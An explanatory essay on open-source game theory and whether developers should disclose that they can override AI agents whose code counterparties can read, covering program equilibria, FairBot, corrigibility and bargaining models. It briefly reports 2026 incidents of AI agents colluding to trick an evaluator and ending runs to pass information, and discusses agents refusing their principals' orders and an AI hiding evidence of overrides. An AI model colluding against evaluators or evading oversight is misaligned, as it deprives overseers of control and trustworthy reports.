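# Telling counterparties that a developer can override an AI agent, when agents can read each other's code

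## How agents that read each other's code can cooperate, and what an override changes

Open-source game theory studies players who can read each other's decision procedures before they act. The players are usually computer programs, but the same mathematics applies to companies that publish their bylaws. The field's central finding is that these players can sustain agreements that ordinary players cannot, because each can check what the other will do and make its own behaviour depend on the result.

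The finding matters more now that companies deploy AI agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists reading source code among the ways these agents may differ from human players, since it offers forms of commitment that people lack. It also lists the possibility that humans will try to reprogram their agents' preferences during a game, which could undermine those commitments. A promise written in code has value because the code will run, and a developer who can halt, redirect or rewrite the agent can stop it from running.

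A developer who can override an AI agent has to decide whether to tell the counterparty, meaning the other agent or the person or firm behind it. Disclosure might make the agent's promises worthless, show the counterparty where to apply pressure, or let both sides cooperate on stated conditions. Little research addresses this choice directly, so much of the answer depends on applying results about related problems, starting with a very small game.

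### Why ordinary players defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this (the first number in each cell goes to player 1):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and so does player 2, because the game is symmetric. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices such that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

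Talking beforehand does not help. If player 2 promises to cooperate and player 1 believes it, player 1 has even more reason to defect and take the 5. This argument assumes that the table includes every payoff. Critch (2016) points out about a similar table, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, that if defectors lose reputation, that loss belongs in the payoffs, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

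### Submitting a program instead of a choice

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it returns an action. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Researchers have since had language models play program games, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

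A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game where the moves are programs.

The simplest programs ignore what they read and always cooperate or always defect. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other program, such as one that always defects, the texts no longer match, so player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, even though the game is played only once, with no reputation at stake and no court to enforce anything.

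The trick is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. It fails if one programmer adds a comment or writes the same rule in another language, because the texts then differ and the two programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot for this reason, and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

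Reading code adds possible equilibrium outcomes, but it does not force anyone to cooperate. If player 2 submits a program that always defects, player 1 can do no better than to submit the same program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that if players choose definite actions rather than randomizing in an equilibrium of the original game, that equilibrium is also a program equilibrium.

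### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program does, regardless of how the code is written. Barasz and colleagues describe one that they call FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which stops after searching all proofs up to some length. Both are conditional cooperators, programs that cooperate only if they can establish that the other program will cooperate with them.

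Nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after it has found a proof that the other program cooperates. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then the other program really does cooperate. So FairBot never gets the 0, and no opponent gets the 5. An opponent can get at most 3, by cooperating in a way that FairBot can verify.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which surprises almost everyone. Each waits for a proof about the other, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it looks as if both searches will run out and both programs will defect. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, or seen them asked, and all of them got it wrong at first, as had Critch. In later presentations to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, Critch and colleagues found that around 95% expected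 defection even after five minutes of discussion.

Both programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. For any statement *p*, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of *p*, then *p* is true" can also prove *p* itself. Here, *p* is the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose there is a proof of *p*. With a line or two more it becomes a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and likewise a proof that the second one does.
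2. Each FairBot is searching for exactly such a proof about the other. Each finds it and cooperates, so *p* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on the text of the two programs. The proof system can therefore go through them itself, and so it proves "if there is a proof of *p*, then *p* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem the system proves *p*. The proof exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

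Step 4 is valid, though it can feel like cheating. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "if there is a proof of this sentence, then both programs cooperate". If someone had a proof of that sentence, the proof system could check it and combine the sentence with the fact that it has a proof, to prove that both programs cooperate. By step 2, they would then cooperate. So a proof of the sentence would lead to cooperation, which is all the sentence asserts. This reasoning is therefore itself a proof of the sentence, so both programs cooperate without an infinite regress ("I prove that you prove that I prove...").

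The same circularity cannot lead two FairBots to defect, because FairBot has no rule for defecting when it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with the two actions swapped, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

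The original FairBot searches through all possible proofs, so it might never stop. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which makes FairBot a real program that always halts. Two such programs cooperate if the limit is large enough for them to complete the proof, and otherwise defect. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Searching blindly through every string of characters would be impractically slow, but Critch and colleagues note that the programs finish in a fraction of a second if both try the known proof first.

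FairBot also has a limitation that will matter a good deal for overrides. It cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate. If a program's code is too tangled to analyse, FairBot defects, even if that program would have cooperated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, and today's AI agents run on large neural networks. The proofs seem better suited to smart contracts, or to a small readable program that wraps around a model and limits what it can do.

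*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates without relying on proofs. With some small probability, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action, similar to tit for tat in a repeated game. This works even when nobody can interpret the other program. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, and Oesterheld later showed that it also cooperates with FairBot.

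### Which bargains code reading can sustain

Mutual cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes in program games. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach a set of payoffs in some program equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are feasible and individually rational, a result economists would call a folk theorem. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, produces them on average. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its threat point, the most it could earn if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1, because the worst player 2 can do is defect, and player 1's best reply to defection earns 1.

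The program behind the theorem extends the copy-matching idea. Its text contains an agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. If all the submitted texts match, each program plays its part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment for that player. The punished player gets no more than the threat point, and so would have done at least as well by sticking to the agreement.

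The theorem allows lopsided agreements as well as fair ones, because code reading makes demands credible just as it does other commitments. Suppose, using the payoffs above (the numbers are not Tennenholtz's), that under the agreement player 1 always cooperates, while player 2 cooperates half the time and defects half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. This is an equilibrium because any other program earns player 1 at most 1. Player 2 could raise its share of defections to two thirds, at which point player 1 would average exactly 1 and could do just as well by refusing.

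Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, which rules out some good outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, give the example of two firms that may enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10 and the other earns nothing, but if both enter, they earn 1 each. Tossing a coin to decide which firm enters is efficient and fair, and earns each firm 5 on average. Independent randomising earns them at most about 2.8 each. Kalai and colleagues show that in two-player games, commitment devices that respond to each other and include a jointly controlled lottery can sustain every individually rational outcome, including those that require players to randomise jointly. Players can still choose to make no commitment and play the original game.

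### What a developer override is

A developer override is a developer's power to halt an agent, change its action or rewrite it after others have read its code but before it acts. A developer who edits the program before anyone reads it has submitted a different program, which the theory above already covers.

The weakest kind of override, a halt-only override, can only stop the agent. Its effect depends on how the game treats an agent that returns no answer. Oesterheld's definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma program game either allows only programs that halt or assigns a default outcome to those that don't, with defection as the suggested default. If failing to halt counts as defection, a developer who can stop the agent can make it defect. If stopping the agent instead cancels the deal for both sides, the developer can prevent the deal but cannot collect the payoff of 5. A stronger override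 lets the developer choose the agent's action, and the strongest lets the developer replace the program, which changes this action and all later ones. An override is discretionary when the developer may step in at any time, for any reason, and choose any action.

Overrides also differ in where they are implemented. An override can be a visible branch in the agent's code that checks for an instruction from the developer and follows it, so anyone who reads the code can see it. It can also be a host-level override, which lies outside the code. Whoever controls the servers can kill the process or swap the file, and whoever controls the training can produce a new model that behaves differently under the same name. Reading the agent's code reveals none of this. Most developers of AI agents presumably have host-level power over them, even if they never write a branch, because they or their suppliers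 run the machines.

Developers have good reasons to want the power to override an agent. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it once someone has switched it off or given it a different goal, so rational agents have default incentives to resist both. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) introduced the word "corrigible" for an AI system that, despite these incentives, cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper lists conditions for corrigibility, and the first in Nayebi's (2026) restatement is that the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.

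The case for keeping such a button is that training is unreliable. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, warns that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. It asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems, which covers nearly every kind of override described above. It also gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, so the model owes no support to a thief who has stolen its weights or to a group of employees acting behind the company's back. This would matter to a counterparty, who has to worry about who can use an override as well as what it does.

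Another reason to keep an override is that cooperation between agents is sometimes harmful. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation between AI agents as a model of collusion against the people who supervise them, and cite reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In those reports, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. A developer who had given up every override could not break up such an arrangement once the agents had bound themselves to it.

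### The program that acts

All the results above assume that the program the counterparty reads is the program that acts. Tennenholtz builds this into the setting, where one shared computer both compares the files and executes them. Critch and colleagues state that their theorems hold where each institution can see the other's "true operating procedures". Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of commitment by delegation to the economist Thomas Schelling, and describe a player as committing by sending an agent with an *irreversible* instruction. In one of their examples, divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer of a known type. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and turn aggressive against everyone else, so both spouses do best to hire a flexible one. The case then settles because the lawyers act according to type. If a client could call the lawyer partway through and order an attack, the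 other side would learn much less from knowing whom the client had hired. Duclaux and colleagues loosen the assumption in one respect, by studying programs that get only partial information about each other.

How an override breaks the assumption depends on where the override is located. The following analysis is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

Suppose FairBot is modified with one line at the top that makes it follow any instruction the developer has sent, and otherwise run as usual. When an ordinary FairBot reads the modified program, it searches for a proof that the program will cooperate. But the program's choice now depends on a message that isn't in the code, and some messages would make it defect. A sound proof system cannot prove that the program cooperates whatever the message, so the search fails and the ordinary FairBot defects. If no message arrives,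 the modified program runs its own search, finds no proof of cooperation because none exists, and also defects. Both sides get 1 instead of 3, even if the developer never intended to step in.

The copy-matching program errs in the opposite direction. Two identical copies still match after the same line is added to the top of each, so they cooperate if neither developer intervenes. But either developer can send the instruction to defect and collect 5 while the other side gets 0, because an instruction from outside does not change the text that the programs compare.

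FairBot's protection also fails if the developer can override the agent from the host and the agent's code doesn't mention it. The code is an ordinary FairBot, so the Löb argument goes through and the counterparty's program cooperates. The proof is valid, but it covers only the code the counterparty read. If the developer swaps in a program that defects before the agent runs, the counterparty gets 0, the payoff FairBot was designed to avoid.

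A developer who keeps an override and discloses it in effect publishes the policy "I will cooperate if you will, unless my developer decides otherwise". A strict proof-searcher treats the exception for the developer as a refusal, and a text-matcher ignores it. This leaves open how a counterparty that can reason about the developer should respond.

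## The view that overridable code is worth only its developer's word

A counterparty who learns about an override can reply that the agent's code no longer matters much. If a human can overrule whatever the agent commits to, the counterparty has to trust the human, and can't learn the human's intentions from the agent's source code. The computer scientist Wei Dai made this argument in a comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017). The essay shares its title with the paper by Soares and colleagues but uses the word more broadly. Christiano's corrigible AI helps its users find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, and helps them acquire resources and "remain in effective control of them".

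Dai worries that human control could undermine one hope for AI, which is that AI systems will cooperate better than people do because they can be more transparent. If humans stay in control of the resources, they can override any binding commitment an AI makes, so no AI could trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user.

To escape this problem, an AI would have to bind itself against its user's orders, as the short story *April 15, 2040* illustrates. An AI assistant wants to sign an agreement not to commit tax fraud, and its user, a taxpayer, asks whether they could sign and then cheat anyway. The assistant answers that it must first commit never to break the agreement, "not even if you order me to". The user then suggests signing and hiring a different assistant. That fails too, but only because the assistant has to attach a copy of this year's tax return to its signature. A promise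 about the assistant's own conduct would not have bound a user who could replace it. In a comment on the story, Dai pointed out that even an AI that starts out corrigible has to give up its corrigibility to sign such an agreement.

Taken literally, the argument implies that a counterparty who sees a 90% chance that the developer will leave the agent alone can be at most 90% sure that the agent will follow its code, however clear the code is. Readable code still removes doubt about what the agent would do if nobody interfered. How much the remaining doubt matters depends on what the developer stands to gain by interfering.

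### What the override is worth in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to illustrate this with numbers. The calculations do not come from a published paper.

Suppose both players submit conditional cooperators, and player 1's developer also has a discretionary override that carries no penalty. If both programs run undisturbed, each side gets 3. But if player 2's program is going to cooperate, player 1's developer can force a defection and get 5, a gain of 2. A developer who cares only about these payoffs will therefore use the override every time. Player 2 can predict this, so it submits a program that defects instead. Both sides then get 1, and player 1's developer would have been better off without the override.

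An override that fires only by accident does much less damage. Suppose it fires with probability *q*, regardless of what anyone wants, and makes player 1's agent defect. Player 2 expects 3(1 − *q*) from cooperating but only 1 from defecting, because player 1's program reads player 2's code and defects in return. Player 2 therefore does at least as well by cooperating if 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 1, which means *q* ≤ 2/3. If both agents have the same fault, and the faults are independent, each player's gains from its own fault partly offset its losses from the other's. Each player then averages 3 − *q* − *q*², which is more than 1 unless the overrides always fire.

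A tolerance of two thirds seems high, and it depends on the mild payoffs in the table. If player 2 lost ten points by cooperating with a defector, rather than earning zero, the limit on *q* would drop from 67% to about 15%.

The same formula applies if *q* stands for the counterparty's doubt about the developer. A developer's word can support cooperation in this game if the counterparty sees at least a one-in-three chance that the developer will keep it. But the developer becomes more tempted to override the agent once the counterparty has decided to cooperate, while that decision doesn't make a mechanical fault more likely.

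The override cost, *c*, can deter the developer from overriding. It is whatever the developer loses by using the override, such as damages under a contract, lost customers or the expense of interrupting a running system. The developer gets 5 − *c* by overriding and 3 by not overriding, so it keeps its promise when *c* > 2. Damages count only to the extent that the developer expects to pay them. If the counterparty could prove an override in half of all cases, damages alone would have to exceed 4 to deter the developer.

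The conditions can be stated for any Prisoner's Dilemma, where *T* is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection and *S* from cooperating with a defector.

| Player 1's override | Player 2 can cooperate if | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use, and the developer cares only about payoffs | never | never |
| Fires by accident with probability *q* | *q* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*R* − *S*) | *q* ≤ 2/3 |
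| Costs the developer *c* to use | *c* > *T* − *R* | *c* > 2 |

The agent's code is worth only the developer's word in the sense that the counterparty can't read *q* or *c* from it. The counterparty has to estimate both from what it knows about the developer and the developer's contracts and past behaviour.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

FairBot would refuse to cooperate in all three cases if the override were visible in the code. A counterparty that wants to act on probabilities needs a different program. Duclaux and colleagues supply one as part of a theory of partial transparency. In their version of a program game, each program receives a belief about the opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs that the opponent may have submitted, with a probability for each. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the true program, and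 with no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits. Most real cases lie in between. For example, a firm may be able to query another firm's model without seeing its weights, or may know only which family the model belongs to.

Their probabilistic variant of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the listed programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches some threshold. In the example with the faulty override, player 2 would break even with a threshold of one third. Unlike FairBot, this program can lose to a defector, since the opponent may turn out to be one of the programs that it did not count.

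Duclaux and colleagues then ask when partial information is useless. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it submits, any belief it receives and any action, it could substitute a program that takes that action and that the opponent cannot tell from the original. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

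The proof is short:

1. Take any supposed equilibrium, and let player 1 swap in a program that looks the same to player 2 but plays player 1's best reply to player 2's action.
2. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it does the same thing as before.
3. Player 1 has therefore gained, unless it was already playing its best reply. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so it must have been.
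4. The same holds for player 2. Two actions that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The following application to overrides is an inference from the theorem and is not in the paper. A developer can be modeled as submitting both the agent's code and a private plan for using the override. The counterparty can see the code and, if the developer has disclosed it, the existence of the override, but it can't see the plan. Whatever the code and plan, the developer could have submitted the same code with a plan to force any given action, and the counterparty would have seen no difference. A free discretionary override therefore gives the developer undetectable deviations.

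Overridable code is still worth only its developer's word when the override is disclosed, because disclosure tells the counterparty that the developer can intervene but not whether they will. The developer may also announce what they plan to do, but a developer who intends to cheat can make the same announcement.

Testing the agent does not help much either. Duclaux and colleagues note that if one side sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the other side can deviate undetected on all the remaining inputs. So tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from real interactions. A developer with an override can evade testing even more easily, by not using the override while the counterparty is testing the agent.

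The argument holds only if the override carries no penalty and stays hidden until the counterparty has acted. If using it lowers the developer's payoff by *c*, step 3 of the proof shows only that, in equilibrium, no player can gain *more than c* by changing its action. Mutual cooperation then survives if *c* is at least 2, with the developer indifferent at exactly 2. The override must also be able to produce the tempting action. A halt-only override doesn't strictly meet the definition, because it cannot turn defection into cooperation. But if the game counts a halted agent as a defector, the developer can still switch from cooperation to defection, which is the only switch that raises its payoff, and cooperation still collapses.

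The theorem also does not affect agreements that nobody wants to break. If lost reputation lowers the payoff from defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game, and neither developer has to give up any overrides.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a one-sided version of the theorem, which applies when only one developer has an override. In any equilibrium without randomising, a player who can deviate undetectably must be playing a best reply, even if the other player's program is completely transparent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that player 1, whose developer has the override, defects, and so player 2 does too. A single free override is enough to bring both players' payoffs down to 1. Player 2's developer gains nothing by having given up its own override, because its transparent program can reward only what it can observe, and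 it can't observe player 1's real choice. The outcome can be quite different in games where the best reply depends on what the other side does, since one side can commit and the other can only respond.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

Economists studied much the same problem with human agents. In a standard example, a firm's owner signs a contract with a manager, who then decides how much to produce in competition with other firms. If the contract rewards high output, rivals who know about it may produce less. The contract is useful because it commits the manager to do something the owner might not choose when the time comes. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, review these models and point out that they assume rivals can observe the contract and the parties cannot renegotiate it. An agent's code corresponds to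 the contract, and an override casts doubt on both assumptions.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract the other side cannot see can do very little if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between a principal (the one who hires) and an agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The Nash equilibrium outcomes are then the same with and without the agent, much as in the theorem on undetectable deviations. But Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or to share risk can also commit the agent.

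Something similar might happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer caps what its purchasing agent can spend, to keep the agent from making an expensive mistake. A seller who knows that such caps are common has some reason to believe the agent when it says it can't pay more, even if the seller can't inspect the cap. This works only if the developer wouldn't lift the cap for a good enough deal.

Published code combined with a host-level override looks more like a 1995 model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard. As Gerratana and Koçkesen describe it, a principal announces a contract publicly and may then rewrite it in secret. The agent then learns something that affects its payoff, and either quits or plays against an outside party, with both moving at the same time. The public announcement can still commit the principal in some games, even though everyone knows that the principal may have changed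 the contract. This depends on whether a stronger move by one side makes the other want to move more or less strongly, and on whether each side's action helps or harms the other.

That result is encouraging for disclosure, but it relies on the agent having information that the principal lacks. A 1988 model by Dewatripont, which Gerratana and Koçkesen also summarise, has the same feature. In that model, a firm signs a contract with its labour union to keep a competitor out of the market. The contract can deter the competitor even though the union may offer a new contract after the competitor enters, because by then the firm knows something that the union doesn't.

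Gerratana and Koçkesen explain why contracts can't change the outcome without some friction of this kind. To change it, a contract has to commit the agent to doing something at some point that is bad for its own side, such as rejecting an offer that is better than nothing. This is meant to work as a threat that never has to be carried out. But if the other side defies the threat, both parties to the contract gain by tearing it up, and the other side knows this beforehand. The only outcomes left are the subgame perfect ones, in which every player would want to carry out its threats and promises if the time came.

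They then use an ultimatum game to show how a commitment can survive. Player 1 makes a low or a high offer. Player 2 earns 1 by accepting the low offer, 3 by accepting the high one, and nothing by rejecting either. Player 2 would therefore accept even the low offer, so player 1 has no reason to make the high one. Now suppose player 2 signs an insurance-like contract with a third party, who pays player 2 one unit if player 2 rejects the offer (leaving out the third party's fixed fee). Rejecting a low offer now earns player 2 as much as accepting it, so player 2 can credibly threaten to reject, and player 1 makes the high offer.

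If the third party could see a low offer arrive, player 2's threat to reject it would not be credible. Rejecting leaves player 2 and the third party with a total of 0, while accepting leaves them with a total of 1, so the third party would pay player 2 a little extra to accept. If the third party cannot see the offer, it can't tell whether a player 2 who asks to renegotiate has really received a low offer or has received a high one and would have accepted anyway. It therefore refuses to renegotiate, and the threat remains credible.

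The same device fails in their other example, a battle of the sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 would like to commit to its own favourite whatever player 1 does. No renegotiable contract lets it do so, even if the third party is uninformed. The published version of the paper, *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2012), finds that renegotiable contracts still have some effect in a large class of games, but none in others.

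This suggests that a developer's ignorance can protect a commitment. A developer with a hundred thousand agents negotiating at once may not know what any one of them has just been offered, and so may not know when it would gain from an override. But AI agents' commitments are probably less secure than the economic results suggest. Both parties to a contract must agree to renegotiate it, while a developer can override an agent without asking it. And a corrigible agent in Christiano's broad sense keeps its developer informed, which removes the ignorance that protected the commitment.

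### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted part of Dai's argument. He agreed that a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties could not be corrigible by either of them, and said this was a big reason such an AI seems a bit scary. He often imagines making it corrigible by some judiciary instead, which wouldn't have to be fast or cheap enough to enforce the agreement itself. He acknowledged that someone then has to construct the judiciary, which raises the same questions again.

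His main reply was that Dai had conflated whether people can delegate effectively to an AI with whether they can use AI to make binding commitments. If people have any way to bind themselves, a person who has done so can delegate to a corrigible AI, because the AI obeys the person and the person has good reason to keep the promise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the developer could sign an enforceable contract under which it expects to pay more than 2 for using the override. Its agent would remain fully corrigible and would cooperate because the developer would now want it to. Similarly, a company can overrule its purchasing manager at any time, but suppliers still sell to it because they can take it to court and because it wants to buy from them again.

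Christiano's reply seems right wherever courts or reputations work. But it gives up most of what made readable code exciting, because Tennenholtz's programs needed neither, whereas Christiano's humans need some such mechanism to bind them before the AI is involved. That is a problem for strangers in different jurisdictions, for deals too small to sue over, and for states, which have no court above them that can reliably enforce a judgment. The reply explains how people can cooperate despite the limit Dai described, without raising that limit.

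The two problems are also harder to separate than the reply suggests, because a capable AI can help its owner escape the mechanism meant to bind the owner. In *April 15, 2040*, the tax authority proposes its agreement because it can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, even with AI auditors. A developer's AI could similarly weaken the override cost. Suppose the damages for an override are 5 and the counterparty can prove half of all overrides. The developer expects to lose 2.5, which is enough to keep it honest. If its AI gets better at hiding the evidence, so that the counterparty can prove only a third of overrides, the expected loss drops to about 1.7 and the promise fails, even though the contract and the agent's published code are unchanged.

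### Binding the agent to a law or a treaty

Proposals for law-following AI address this gap with agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. One suggested use is a deal between two AI companies to adopt common safety measures and share the profits from advanced AI. Each company might fear that the other's agents will hide money to avoid sharing it or corrupt the courts meant to enforce the deal. The companies could agree to use only law-following agents, instruct those agents to treat the deal as binding on them, and let a neutral inspector check the agents in confidence. This supports Christiano's position because it would help keep the human's promise enforceable, but it works by making the agents a little less obedient.

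*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, extends the idea to states. A treaty-following agent carries out its principal's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. The article argues that if the technical and legal problems can be solved, such agents would let states make verifiable, self-executing commitments. The agent would refuse a government's order to violate the treaty, which prevents the simplest kind of override.

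Host-level overrides are harder to address. A government that runs the servers can retrain its agents or replace them with ones that follow no treaty, just as the taxpayer in the story could have hired a different assistant. The replacements may look identical from the outside, so the government could again deviate without being detected. Other states would have to keep checking which agents it is running, but the article lists intrusive monitoring among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, since inspections can expose sensitive information. The article also proposes making states legally responsible for what their treaty-following agents do. This resembles Christiano's solution, in which the principal pays for a breach, and again raises the difficulty of making a state pay.

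Whether a government can break a treaty by switching off its agents also depends on what the treaty requires. The article envisages treaties that can compel agents to act as well as restrain them. Switching the agents off doesn't breach a ban on attacking another country's power grid, because agents that aren't running can't attack it. But if the treaty requires the government to share the benefits of AI and its agents deliver them, the government can break its promise by shutting them down, without giving any unlawful order.

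## The view that a disclosed override invites exploitation

An override can undo an agent's refusals as well as its promises. If a developer programs its sales agent never to accept less than a certain price, buyers who know the developer can override that limit have a reason to offer less and wait for the developer to give way. The developer is tempted to concede here, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was tempted to take more than the agent had agreed to.

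The worry is much older than AI agents. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator who cannot concede is often stronger than one who can, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But if the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the seller can only accept or refuse $16,000, unless he has already bound himself to a price of $19,000. Schelling thought that governments gain in the same way when they negotiate within limits set by a legislature that evidently won't reconvene in time to change them.

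An AI agent with a fixed limit is like a buyer's agent who has no authority to go above a set price, and a developer with an override is like the buyer's board, which can meet at any moment to change that price.

### The demand game

A small hypothetical game, not taken from a published paper, illustrates the possible loss. An agent and a counterparty have 10 units to split. Under its published code, the agent refuses any share below 5. The counterparty reads the code and then demands either 5 or 8. The demand is locked, meaning that the counterparty has bound itself not to lower it. If the two positions are incompatible, both get 0.

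| Counterparty locks | Agent follows its code | Developer can override for free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each side gets 5 | Each side gets 5 |
| 8 | Both sides get 0 | Developer concedes and gets 2, counterparty gets 8 |

If nobody can override the agent, the counterparty gets 5 units by locking in a demand for 5 and nothing by locking in a demand for 8, so it demands 5. If the developer can override the agent, a counterparty that locks in 8 leaves the developer to choose between 2 and 0, and the developer takes the 2. The counterparty foresees this and locks in 8, so the developer gets 2 units instead of the 5 it would have had without the override.

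Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law for this situation. A commitment works by leaving the other side with the "last clear chance" to avoid the outcome that both want to avoid. The agent's code leaves that chance with the counterparty, and the override hands it back to the developer. (An override that can only halt the agent does not have this effect, because a halted agent concedes nothing.)

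The refusal can be restored if overriding the agent reduces the developer's payoff by *c*. Conceding then leaves the developer with 2 − *c*, so if *c* > 2 the developer lets the deal fail, and the counterparty does better to lock 5. This threshold matches the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma only by coincidence, since the 2 is now the share that the counterparty leaves the developer rather than the gain from cheating.

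The threshold also depends on the counterparty having only two demands to choose from. If it can lock any demand, it will leave the developer just enough to make conceding worthwhile. With *c* = 3, for example, the counterparty can lock 6.9. The developer takes the remaining 3.1, pays 3 for the override and keeps 0.1. The agent's refusal is safe only once *c* reaches 5. A smaller cost still makes the counterparty demand less, but the developer then spends nearly all of its share on the override.

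The game also favors the counterparty by assuming that its demand cannot be changed. If the counterparty is an AI agent whose developer also has an override, its demand of 8 may be no firmer than the refusal it is meant to overcome.

### When both sides can back down at a price

Economists have modelled bargaining in which either side can back down from its demand but loses something by doing so. None of the models below concerns AI agents, so applying them to overrides is an inference.

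In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, two players each announce the share of a cake they want, and both know each other's cost of settling for less. If the demands conflict, a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, divides the cake after allowing for those costs. The model has a single equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down. The players reach agreement without waste, so the costs affect only how the cake is divided.

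Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces the formula with a simple choice: after conflicting demands, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. In the simplest version, player 1 pays *k*₁ for each unit it concedes and player 2 pays *k*₂. Agreed shares *z*₁ and *z*₂ then have to satisfy

*k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) ≤ *z*₂/*z*₁ ≤ (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁.

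Suppose that player 1 is a counterparty that loses 4 for every unit it concedes, and player 2 is the developer. Applying the formula to the 10 units gives these ranges:

| Developer's cost per unit conceded | Developer's share of 10 units |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

A developer whose override costs almost nothing gets at most about 2, as in the demand game, while one whose cost matches the counterparty's gets about half. In equilibrium neither player incurs a cost, because they make compatible demands from the start.

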